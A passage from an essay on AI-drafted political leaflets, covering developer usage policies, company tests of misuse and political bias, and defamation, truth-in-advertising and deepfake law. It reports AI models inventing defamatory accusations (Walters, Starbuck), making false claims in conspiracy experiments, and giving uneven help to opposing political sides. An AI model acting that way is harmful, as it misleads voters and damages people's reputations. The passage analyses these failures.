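A developer's small contributions to individual leaflets can add up to a large one. If campaigns request two million drafts containing quotations, and the model distorts a quotation in one of every 1,000, it will produce 2,000 distorted drafts. Each user who prints one is responsible for that leaflet, but the developer is responsible for the error rate and might prevent more deception with a modest improvement in training than any single campaign could.

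Five people who approved draft D are not each a fifth to blame, even though five people who owed Lind the cost of a correction could each pay a fifth. Suppose the candidate and the campaign manager both noticed the missing clause, and either could have stopped the leaflet. Each did exactly what would have been wrong if they had been alone, and the other's involvement doesn't excuse it.

A person bears less responsibility when they had good reason to rely on someone else's check. A printer can leave the facts to the campaign, and a volunteer can reasonably trust a manager who says they have compared every quotation with the transcript. But a message can go out unchecked when the manager assumes the tool checked it, the candidate assumes the manager did, and the AI firm's terms leave checking to the user.

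Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military chain of command can determine who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. A campaign could apply this idea by requiring one named person to read and approve each leaflet. This rule wouldn't cover the developer, which takes no orders from the campaign, but it would keep people in the campaign from assuming that someone else had checked the leaflet.

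### Whether voters are owed notice of AI drafting

Many voters dislike campaigns writing with AI. In a survey of 1,199 Americans in April 2024, Jungherr and colleagues found that 55% saw it as a norm violation and 63% were worried by it. But 53% also called it a violation for campaigns to use AI for transcription, which can hardly wrong a voter, compared with 68% for deepfakes attacking an opponent. Much of the objection to AI writing may therefore be a general dislike of AI in politics.

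Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Some read that they would talk to a human campaigner, others to an AI chatbot. On seven-point scales, people rated the chatbot less acceptable than the human, by 0.58 points in the US and 0.55 in the UK, and judged the organisation behind it more harshly, by 0.55 and 0.48. They were just as willing to take part in a conversation with the chatbot as with the human.

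In the UK, the chatbot's disadvantage on several measures was larger when it was only meant to inform than when it was meant to persuade. People evidently care who is talking to them, even when nobody is trying to change their minds. This supports telling voters when they are talking to a machine. The finding is much weaker evidence about leaflets, because the experiment described conversations rather than AI-drafted text and every participant imagined hearing from the opposing side.

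The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that two identical texts can deserve different reactions if different processes produced them, and that readers want whoever asserts a claim to stake some reputation on it. This argument applies to leaflets, and it is a good reason to care whether the challenger has read and checked the leaflet. Readers can't learn this from an "AI-generated" label, which would be equally true of a draft the challenger spent an evening correcting and one that went straight to the printer. The label might also encourage readers to blame the software for both.

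Candidates have never had to announce that a speechwriter wrote their speeches, and there seems to be little reason to treat software that does the same job differently. For an ordinary leaflet, campaigns owe voters the name of the person or group behind it and sources they can check. Disclosing AI drafting becomes a matter of honesty when the text implies a human author. For example, a fundraising email that begins "I sat down at my kitchen table tonight to write to you" is a lie if a model wrote it instead of the candidate.

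## The rules AI companies set for political writing

Whether the Alder City challenger can get a leaflet written depends partly on which company's model the drafting tool uses. OpenAI forbids its customers from producing campaign messages at scale, even honest ones. Anthropic allows campaign messages that aren't misleading. Both companies' current usage policies took effect in November 2026, shortly after the midterm vote.

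Usage policies are rules for customers, and a company can close the account of anyone who breaks them. OpenAI also publishes a document describing how its models should behave, called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's equivalent is called Claude's constitution. If the challenger prints draft D, the usage policy applies to what the challenger did, and the behaviour document applies to what the model wrote.

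### Rules for customers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that campaigning here means "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use the models for internal memos, research and data analysis, and to draft speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use them to create campaign emails and texts, choose which voter gets which message, or run a chatbot for the public. Segmented messages are prohibited even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. OpenAI says the restrictions are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

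A leaflet for 50,000 households is almost certainly scaled messaging, so the challenger would break this rule with any of the four drafts, including draft A. The rule has advantages, since OpenAI can apply it without deciding whether a claim about burglary is misleading, and it applies equally to Lind and the challenger. But it has little to do with manipulation. The challenger could ask for a speech containing draft D's clipped quotation, and only OpenAI's separate ban on deceit would prohibit it.

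Anthropic has relaxed its rule on political writing twice. In June 2024, it prohibited customers from promoting any "candidate, party, issue or position". Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that this ban had also obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing, so the company narrowed it to deception, disruption of elections, and voter targeting. According to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026), the November 2026 version no longer contains the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data".

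The table compares the two companies' current rules, drawing on the pages above and on Anthropic's *Usage Policy*.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign messages | Prohibited at scale | Allowed unless false or misleading |
| Messages tailored to individual voters | Prohibited | No general ban |
| Imitating a real person | Prohibited without consent if it could confuse people about what is authentic | Prohibited if content falsely appears to come from a real candidate, including undisclosed synthetic media |
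| Hiding who is behind a message | Prohibits fake endorsements, fake voter letters and similar material | Prohibits concealing the sponsor |
| Chatbots that talk to voters | Prohibited for campaigning | Allowed if they disclose that they are AI |

Under Anthropic's rules, the challenger could print draft A. Draft D clearly breaks the ban on "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts". Draft B probably breaks it too, but the policy doesn't define "misleading", so someone has to judge what readers will conclude from the 32%. Draft C gives readers no information, true or false. The nearest rule covers products that use manipulative techniques to impair people's decisions, and it would have to be read very broadly to cover a five-word headline.

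Both companies' rules would prohibit the "Alder City Safety Forum", the invented group used to hide the challenger's name. It is less clear whether Anthropic's policy would prohibit an ad like the Schumer deepfake. That ad carried an AI label, so it might satisfy the rule on synthetic media but still break the rule on misleading information.

Google's December 2024 generative AI policy and Meta's 2025 terms for its Llama 4 models also prohibited impersonation and deception, but neither banned campaign writing in general. Meta's terms are harder to enforce because anyone can download a Llama model and run it on their own computer, so Meta has no account to close.

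### Rules for the model

The behaviour documents mostly cover how a model treats the person it is talking to. OpenAI's Model Spec, as summarised in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), says ChatGPT shouldn't manipulate users, or hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them in some direction. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a principle in Claude's constitution that the model should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour.

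These rules would make no sense for a leaflet, whose purpose is to nudge people, so both companies allow one-sided writing on request. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution applies its honesty standards to sincere assertions, which don't include persuasive text that a user has requested. The 2025 version of the Model Spec let the model write persuasive political material for a broad audience, but prohibited material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them.

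This is sensible as far as the user is concerned. The challenger asked for an attack on Lind and knows the result is one-sided, so the model hasn't misled the challenger by leaving out Lind's achievements. The voters who read the leaflet didn't ask for it, but the constitution gives them some protection, since it lists not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf among the habits of a good professional. That rules out draft D. To judge draft B, the model would still need a test of when a true statistic deceives someone.

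The constitution also has a standard for the model's own influence on people. The model should appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is very close to the test for fitting emotions. If Anthropic extended this standard to text that a model writes for others, draft C would fail.

OpenAI's rules for its models allow them to write persuasive texts for a broad audience, but its rules for customers forbid creating such texts at scale. The second rule is hard to apply because the model usually has too little information to determine whether a draft will end up in a speech or in 50,000 letterboxes. OpenAI has to rely on the customer's honesty, or on monitoring how the customer uses the account.

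### What a drafting tool can do with a request

A tool could simply comply with the challenger's brief. This is clearly right for draft A and for most one-sided advocacy. Candidates shouldn't have to prove that their cause is good before they can get help from software. If a tool warns about balance every time a leaflet takes a side, users will stop reading its warnings, including the important one.

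Draft B needs more than that. The tool could write the headline and add a note to the user: "Burglary was higher in 2019, so readers may wrongly take this as a record." The note takes five seconds to read and leaves the decision with the person who is responsible for the leaflet. Voters don't see the note, so it protects them only if the user acts on it, but the user can no longer claim not to have known. The main risk to fairness is that a tool could add such notes to one party's drafts more often than to the other's.

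A tool can also prompt the user for a source. This suits quotations that aren't in the brief and figures that would be damaging if wrong. Prompting for every claim would make the tool useless to a volunteer with one evening to finish a leaflet. If the tool prompts only for claims the model doesn't recognise, it could favour incumbents. The model's training data probably includes more about a sitting mayor's record than about a newcomer's complaints, so most of the prompts would go to the newcomer.

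An honest alternative is often better than a warning. The tool could add the 2019 comparison to draft B's headline, or replace draft C's question with the actual risk and ask for the challenger's plan. The user still gets a usable attack on Lind's record. But the tool has to mention the change. If it presents the softened text as the strongest version it could write, it deceives the user, and a campaign can't tell whether its opponent got the same treatment.

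Refusal makes sense when a request has no honest version, as with a fake endorsement or an invented confession. The tool can also refuse only part of a request. If asked for draft D, it could decline to cut Lind's sentence and still write the rest of the leaflet.

Free speech is the strongest objection to refusing more than that. A few developers supply the models behind many drafting tools, so a rule against "divisive" messages, for example, would make some political opinions harder to express than others. A company is free to decline work, as a printer is, but a customer turned away by one printer can usually find another. The objection is much weaker against refusing a clipped quotation, because the challenger is free to criticise Lind's policy on patrols and can do so without reversing what Lind said.

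The rules depend on the tool as well as the model. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude's standing instructions included avoiding persuasive rhetoric and unsolicited political opinions. Anthropic uses such instructions on Claude.ai, its consumer service. A firm that builds a campaign product on the same model writes its own instructions and is unlikely to prohibit persuasive rhetoric.

### Evidence of enforcement

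The companies' reports on political misuse concentrate on covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines these as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes by people who hide their identity or intentions. In that case, OpenAI banned accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that wrote posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds as part of a campaign against new data centres. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

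These cases are evidence that the companies look for deception and sometimes find it, but they can't be used to estimate how much the companies miss. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. They are also very different from the Alder City case, where the challenger signs the leaflet and wants voters to remember the name.

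In an early case involving a domestic campaign, OpenAI banned the start-up Delphi in January 2024 for making Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political group supporting him. According to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the group planned to try again with an open-source model. The ban ended OpenAI's involvement, but it may not have kept the chatbot from reaching voters.

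Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) also estimated how common violations are, using 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and requests that violated the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. In a sample of 250,000, that would be five conversations, too few for a precise estimate. The count could also miss a request for "something stronger" that ends in a clipped quotation, because it might not look like a violation. The US figures cover the consumer service, while professional campaigns may use specialist products.

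In April 2026, Anthropic reported testing its models on 300 harmful requests, such as generating election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as creating campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one. Even a perfect score on 300 harmful prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%, because a model that fails once in 100 tries would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, the scores fell to 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet.

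Outside researchers have had less trouble getting models to mislead people. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, several leading models made many false claims while arguing for mostly false theories. Those models were older and were following the researchers' instructions, and arguing for a conspiracy theory is a different task from writing a political leaflet. Still, the results are a reason not to rely only on a company's own score.

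Companies can also penalize customers who haven't broken the rules. Rijo notes that Anthropic's previous policy let it act against a customer if it learned of a violation, while the new one requires only a suspicion. The new policy also adds milder penalties, including a warning, which should help because a campaign that wrongly loses its drafting tool in the last week of October can't wait for an appeal.

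### Tests of equal treatment

Developers have strong reasons to show that they treat the parties alike. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* describes how the right has attacked companies over models that supposedly disfavour conservative views.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated test of even-handedness and applied it to six models. A model scores badly if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Fortune lists scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic designed the test and its own model did well, but it published the method and the prompts, and two competitors' models scored higher.

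*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Center for AI Safety, gives a much gloomier picture. The researchers paired subjects that play similar roles for the left and the right, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and asked each model to argue for and against both. GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered milder criticism of particular laws and movements.

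The researchers scored the answers on two measures:

- Sentiment Consistency is meant to capture whether the model uses the same tone and framing for both sides. A second AI model compares the two answers in a pair against a list of 38 manipulation techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side, and finds no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
- Helpfulness Consistency is meant to capture whether the model gives both sides real help. The judging model rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

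The scores below are averages across the dataset, and higher is better.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

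The last two rows show the effect of the researchers' training method on a small, freely available model. For some prompts, the method rewarded helpful answers. For others, it multiplied a score for political balance by a score for helpfulness, so an unhelpful answer received a score of zero, however balanced it was. After training on about 500 prompts of each kind, the model ranked above every leading model in the study. If that result holds for larger models, developers have little excuse for leaving large differences in place.

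The low Sentiment Consistency scores don't contradict Anthropic's high ones. Phan and colleagues consider Anthropic's kind of test similar to their helpfulness measure, and a model can help both sides equally while sounding much warmer about one of them. But their helpfulness measure averages separate ratings, so it doesn't measure consistency. If the three possible ratings count as 0, 50 and 100, a model that helps the left fully and refuses the right would score 50%, the same as a model that gives both sides equally mediocre help.

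The sentiment scores also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.5 produced the published scores, including its own, although the researchers found that other leading models ranked the systems in the same order. A difference in tone can also be justified, because Obama and Reagan had different records and an accurate critic wouldn't give them equally long lists of failures.

### Whether writing for one side is manipulative

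Phan and colleagues want to rule out two shortcuts. A model could hedge every answer, which would be balanced but useless. Or it could adopt whatever framing each request invites, attacking gun control for one user and gun rights for the next. They regard each answer of the second kind as manipulative in itself, in favour of the side the request suggested.

That is plausible when someone asks a question. A student who types "Why is capitalism harmful?" may want to understand the subject and could easily mistake a fierce one-sided answer for the model's overall assessment. This mistake is more likely because people tend to see AI as better informed and less biased than a person.

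It is much less plausible when someone orders a leaflet. The challenger knows the leaflet is an attack on Lind, and Lind's campaign can order an attack on the challenger from the same tool. If both get equally good work, the tool hasn't favoured either candidate. If it moved both leaflets towards the middle, a candidate who couldn't afford a human speechwriter would lose out. A developer could cause this by applying the training method to campaign writing, because the method gives the highest reward for balance to answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example.

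The paper's own reasoning supports the case for advocacy. Phan and colleagues observe that a person who says "I hate cats" isn't necessarily biased against cats, since they may dislike all animals equally. By the same logic, equally harsh leaflets about two candidates are consistent, and a measure of the difference between paired answers should give them full marks. A judge that marks them down is objecting to how each leaflet is argued, which needs a separate standard.

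Offering advocacy equally isn't enough to make it legitimate, though. Suppose the tool clips Lind's sentence for the challenger and then clips one of the challenger's sentences for Lind. It has treated the campaigns equally but misled voters both times. Writing advocacy on request is defensible only if the tool also refuses to deceive readers, no matter who asks.

Equal treatment means applying the same rule to every campaign, even if that produces more objections to one than to another. If one campaign's brief contains three false claims and the other's contains none, the tool should object three times to the first. Vargiu and Nai reported that models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, so a tool following a neutral accuracy rule might object to conservative campaigns' messages more often. Those campaigns would have a fair complaint if the errors came from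 the model and not from their briefs. The remedy would be a more accurate model, because relaxing the rule for one party would pass the errors on to voters.

A developer could check for unequal treatment by running the Alder City brief 100 times as written and 100 times with only the two candidates' names and parties swapped, then counting how often the tool cuts the quotation, adds a note or refuses. If the tool added a note 60 times for one party and 40 times for the other, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, but a split of 52 to 48 would be little evidence of unequal treatment. A tool that cut the quotation 30 times for each party would be treating them equally, but it would still be unfit to write leaflets.

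## What the law requires of campaigns and toolmakers

A campaign that breaks an AI company's usage policy can lose its account. If it breaks the law, it may have to pay damages or a fine, and in Minnesota a candidate can forfeit an elected office. But few laws ban manipulation itself. Lawmakers have mostly regulated things that are easier to define, such as false statements, realistic fakes and hidden sponsors. Most rules on AI in elections cover only pictures and sound, and the Alder City leaflet is text.

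### Defamation and the unchecked draft

In the United States, a candidate's main remedy against a false leaflet is to sue for defamation. Mayor Lind, like Masson, is a public figure, and so would have to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) established this standard, called "actual malice", which does not require spite. Lind would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than most civil cases require.

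Suppose the drafting tool invents a claim that Lind took $20,000 from a burglar alarm company, and the challenger prints it without checking. Carelessness alone isn't enough for Lind to win, since recklessness requires serious doubts. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that failing to investigate doesn't prove such doubts, but that publishers may be reckless if they had obvious reasons to distrust their source. Whether a drafting tool is that kind of source depends on what the user knew about it:

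- A volunteer who has never caught the tool in a mistake, and who finds the claim plausible, is probably just negligent.
- A manager who caught the tool inventing two payments last month, and prints a third without looking for a record of it, had an obvious reason for doubt.
- A user who deletes the tool's note "no source found for this payment" has left Lind excellent evidence.
- A challenger who keeps handing out the leaflet after seeing proof that the payment never happened will find it hard to plead ignorance about the later copies.

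Publishing an unchecked AI draft can count as reckless, but failing to check it usually won't prove recklessness by itself. The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) lists circumstances that can help prove actual malice, including a fabricated story, a wildly improbable one, a motive to defame, and a refusal to acknowledge a suspected error. A rival candidate always has a motive, so the other circumstances matter more.

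When the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff has to prove the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication. If a volunteer spotted the false payment but never told the manager who approved the leaflet, Lind could lose. But in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court treated deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice, which limits how far a campaign can protect itself by keeping its decision-makers ignorant.

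### Suits against the developer

Lind might prefer to sue the company that trained the model, which has more money than the challenger. The first US ruling on such a claim went against the plaintiff. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the case. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. The response included a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl was suspicious, found within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented, and never published it, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

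In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings, wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, and so, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, he couldn't meet the tougher standard of actual malice either. He had argued that releasing a model known to make mistakes was negligent, but the judge replied that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

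The ruling is a weak precedent because it comes from a state trial court and Walters left OpenAI's expert evidence unanswered. But it shows how the same facts can help a developer and hurt a user. The law firm Benesch asks whether Riehl could have been liable if he had republished the answer without confirming it. Riehl would have found it hard to claim that he had no doubts about the answer. The warnings that helped OpenAI would have helped Walters prove that Riehl knew the risk. A general warning on every screen would be weaker evidence than a note beside the false sentence, because people stop noticing warnings that never change.

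Robby Starbuck, an American activist, has a stronger case against Google than Walters had against OpenAI in one respect, because he says he told Google about the problem and it did nothing. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the false answer. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products invented accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and participation in the January 6 riot. According to his complaint, he first raised false statements with Google publicly in December 2023, and its legal department received two letters from him before the products generated any of the 22 statements he is suing over. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case.

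The decision means only that Starbuck could win, because at this stage the judge had to accept his allegations as true. Some of them look flimsy. For example, he relies on Google's AI having "admitted" that it was built to damage people like him and had sent falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. A model that generates false criminal records could easily generate a false confession too. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, points out that actual malice depends on what the company knew, not what the AI knew, so the relevant evidence is what Google's staff did with the complaints.

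A developer therefore faces little legal risk from one false draft that nobody reported, and more if it ignores someone who complains repeatedly. Neither suit involved a user who requested an attack and then published it. In Alder City, the challenger would be the obvious person to sue.

### South Australia's ban on misleading advertising

Defamation law protects Lind's reputation but doesn't protect voters from a false claim about burglary that defames nobody. South Australian voters have that protection under section 113 of the state's Electoral Act 1985, which makes it an offence to publish an electoral advertisement containing a supposed statement of fact that is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". Farrell (2026) explains in *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn't everyone else?* that the law doesn't cover opinion or ordinary political speech.

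An advertisement is illegal only if it is both inaccurate and misleading. A true statistic that gives readers the wrong idea is therefore legal, and so is a trivial mistake that misleads nobody.

The Electoral Commission of South Australia says anyone who "authorises, causes or permits" publication of the advertisement can be liable. That includes the candidate or party, but would normally exclude a firm whose software wrote the draft, because the firm has no say in whether the advertisement appears. The maximum fine is A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company or other corporate body.

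The state's electoral commissioner decides first, and can ask the advertiser to withdraw the advertisement and publish a retraction. If the advertiser refuses, the commissioner can go to the Supreme Court, which must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt before ordering either. This procedure is much quicker than a defamation suit, which would normally end long after the election.

In Farrell's example from the 2022 state election, Labor advertised that ambulance "ramping", the time ambulances spend waiting outside full hospitals, was "worse than ever". Ambulances had spent 1,522 hours waiting in February 2022, down from 2,868 in October 2021, so the claim was false. The commissioner told Labor to withdraw the advertisement and publish a retraction.

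| Election | Complaints | Requests for removal | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| 2022 | 122 | 12 | 10% |

We can't tell from these numbers whether the law works. A low share of upheld complaints might mean that campaigns check their facts, that rivals make baseless complaints, or that the law is too narrow to cover much. Farrell cites research in which former political staff described South Australian campaigns as better in tone than those elsewhere, because parties have to check each statement and hold evidence for it before publishing. That seems plausible, and campaigns that use drafting tools need that habit of checking. But the research reports insiders' impressions, and South Australia differs from other states in more ways than this law.

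Critics object that the law makes an election official the judge of political arguments. Parties also use rulings against their opponents as campaign material. Previous commissioners estimated that assessing complaints took almost all their time, and the current one planned to double the number of investigators for the 2026 election. Software that writes leaflets can write complaints just as easily, so that workload could grow. Some lawyers also question whether the law is compatible with the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution, although the state's Supreme Court upheld it more than 30 years ago.

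The Australian Capital Territory has a similar law, which first operated in 2024. The legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng found that everyone she interviewed in the territory's politics supported it, and that there were few complaints. But the parties hadn't changed how they checked their advertisements. Some interviewees criticized slow decisions, the lack of any appeal, and corrections that were less prominent than the original claims. Slow decisions are a serious defect because a correction that arrives after the vote is too late to affect the election.

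### Why the United States has no equivalent

An American version of section 113 would probably not survive in court. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit considered a much narrower law. Minnesota had made it illegal, within 60 days of an election, to knowingly spread materially false information in order to stop someone from voting. A campaign group wanted to tell people that felons still under supervision can't vote. A state statute lets them vote once they leave prison, but the group thinks the statute violates the state constitution.

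The judges ordered a preliminary injunction protecting the group. They held that any law against false political speech must pass strict scrutiny, meaning the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They reasoned that Minnesota could have answered the group instead of punishing it, especially since the state has contact details for every felon under supervision. They also distinguished false political speech from fraud, which the government can punish because the victim relied on the lie and was harmed as a result.

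The judges' confidence that false claims can be answered is well founded when the government knows exactly who needs correcting. That reasoning fits campaign leaflets less well, because Lind may never see a claim sent only to selected households. But a broader law would probably still be struck down. The court relied on its own 2014 decision against a ban on knowingly false claims about ballot questions, and in that case there was no list of readers to correct. It also worried that opponents would use the law to harass each other with lawsuits, much as South Australian parties have used the commissioner's rulings.

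### Laws against deepfakes

American lawmakers have had somewhat more success with synthetic media. No federal statute specifically covers AI in political advertising, but more than 30 states had passed laws that apply to it as of June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The most common requirement is a label on political deepfakes. A few states, including Maryland and Texas, prohibit deceptive ones. Others, such as Montana and Virginia, let people sue over the unauthorised use of their face or voice.

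In most states, a candidate depicted in an advertisement can sue whoever paid for or sponsored it, but in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Penalties elsewhere range from small fines to prison.

Minnesota's deepfake law, the subject of the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), is one of the strictest. It applies to anyone who spreads a deepfake, or agrees by contract to do so, during set periods before an election or party convention. They are liable only if they know it is a deepfake or recklessly disregard whether it is one, lack the depicted person's consent, and intend to harm a candidate or influence the result. The original 2023 version also covered people who should have known it was a deepfake. The current standard is close to actual malice, so a campaign manager who is only careless is unlikely to be liable. State and local candidates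 who break the law can lose their nomination or office. The developer of an AI tool isn't liable unless it helps spread the deepfake.

Courts have struck down laws in two other states and have yet to decide whether Minnesota's is constitutional.

| Law | Who was liable | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | People who distributed deceptive election media | Struck down in August 2025 |
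| California, AB 2655 | Large online platforms | Struck down in August 2025 |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | People who recklessly distributed deceptive election media | Struck down in January 2026 |
| Minnesota's deepfake law | People who spread deepfakes or contracted to | No ruling yet on whether it is constitutional |

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found AB 2839 too broad and vague. The law punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones, a distinction the judge treated as viewpoint discrimination. It covered harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects", which goes beyond the damage to reputation that defamation law requires. Unlike fraud law, it didn't require anyone to have believed the fake. Satirists could publish only if they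 added a disclaimer.

A separate judgment in the same case, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), blocked AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Hawaii chose not to appeal the ruling on its law, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the winning side.

Minnesota's law has survived so far for procedural reasons. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, couldn't challenge it because he labels his videos as parody, so no reasonable viewer would think they were real. Mary Franson, a state legislator who had voted for the law, had reposted the video without the label and did have standing to sue. But the judges denied her an injunction because she had waited 16 months to ask for one. Elon Musk's company X also failed to block the law early on, because the judge found that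 X was unlikely to break it. FindLaw explains that users who spread deepfakes may face charges but the platform won't.

### How far the deepfake laws reach plain text

These laws barely cover written messages. California's definition was limited to "audio or visual media". Minnesota's covers recordings, images and any "technological representation of speech or conduct", a phrase that on its own might include an invented quotation in print. But the material must also be realistic enough to make people believe it depicts the person speaking or acting, which fits a fake video much better than text.

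Hawaii's law, since struck down, went further because its definition could have covered a text advertisement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the definition, which began with "any information, including any video, image, or audio".

South Australia's *Electoral (Miscellaneous) Amendment Act 2024* draws the same boundary in its rules on deepfakes. It prohibits advertisements that show a simulated person doing something the real person never did, unless that person consents in writing. It requires labels on other AI-generated advertisements only if they contain audio or visual content. Anyone who distributes an advertisement that breaks these rules, or causes or permits its distribution, is liable. A distributor has a defence if they took no part in deciding the content and couldn't reasonably have known that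 it broke the ban on simulated people. That defence could protect a printer but not a candidate who approved the advertisement.

The legal line between fake recordings and misleading text makes more sense as a limit on government power than as a way to stop manipulation, since a misquotation in print can mislead people as badly as a fake video. People have generally accepted that a recording shows something that happened, and a ban on false recordings leaves candidates free to argue. A ban on misleading text would draw a court or an official into nearly every campaign dispute.

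The laws can also fail to cover a fake that uses real words. Chuck Schumer did say that every day was getting better for Democrats, so the sponsor of a deepfake of him saying so could argue that it showed only what he had said. A court would have to decide whether the grin added by the deepfake counts as conduct.

### Political advertising in the European Union

The EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It mostly leaves the content of messages to national law and regulates how campaigns present and target them. A political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as one, names its sponsor, and gives access to further details, such as how much the sponsor paid. Online, a campaign can use personal data to target voters only if they have explicitly agreed to that use. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive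 data, such as ethnicity or political opinions.

Under the EU regulation, sponsors have to supply accurate information, firms that prepare or place political advertisements have to keep records, and publishers have to make sure the label appears. A firm that sells a campaign drafting tool might have duties too, because the regulation covers preparing a message as well as publishing it, although it exempts purely ancillary services. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU rather than comply.

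The leaflet would break these rules if the challenger published it under the name "Alder City Safety Forum" without naming the sponsor. The same leaflet could contain draft D and still comply with all of them if it were published under the challenger's own name.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act separates "providers", who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from "deployers", who use one for anything beyond personal, non-professional purposes. In Alder City, the firm that sells the drafting tool is a provider and the challenger's campaign is a deployer. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed some of the Act's duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

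| Rule | Date it applies | Effect of the 2026 amendment | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulative techniques | 2 February 2025 | None | Provider and deployer |
| Disclosure of deepfakes and some AI-written text | 2 August 2026 | None | Deployer |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Extra time for older systems | Provider |
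| Duties for high-risk systems, including those meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027 | Moved from 2 August 2026 | Mainly the provider, with some duties for the deployer |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists December 2026 as the date when the marking requirement applies to systems that were on the market before August. The marks are meant for software to detect, so printing a leaflet removes them.

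**The ban on manipulation.** The law firm CMS dates the ban on prohibited practices to February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI system from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when three further conditions hold:

- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
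- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

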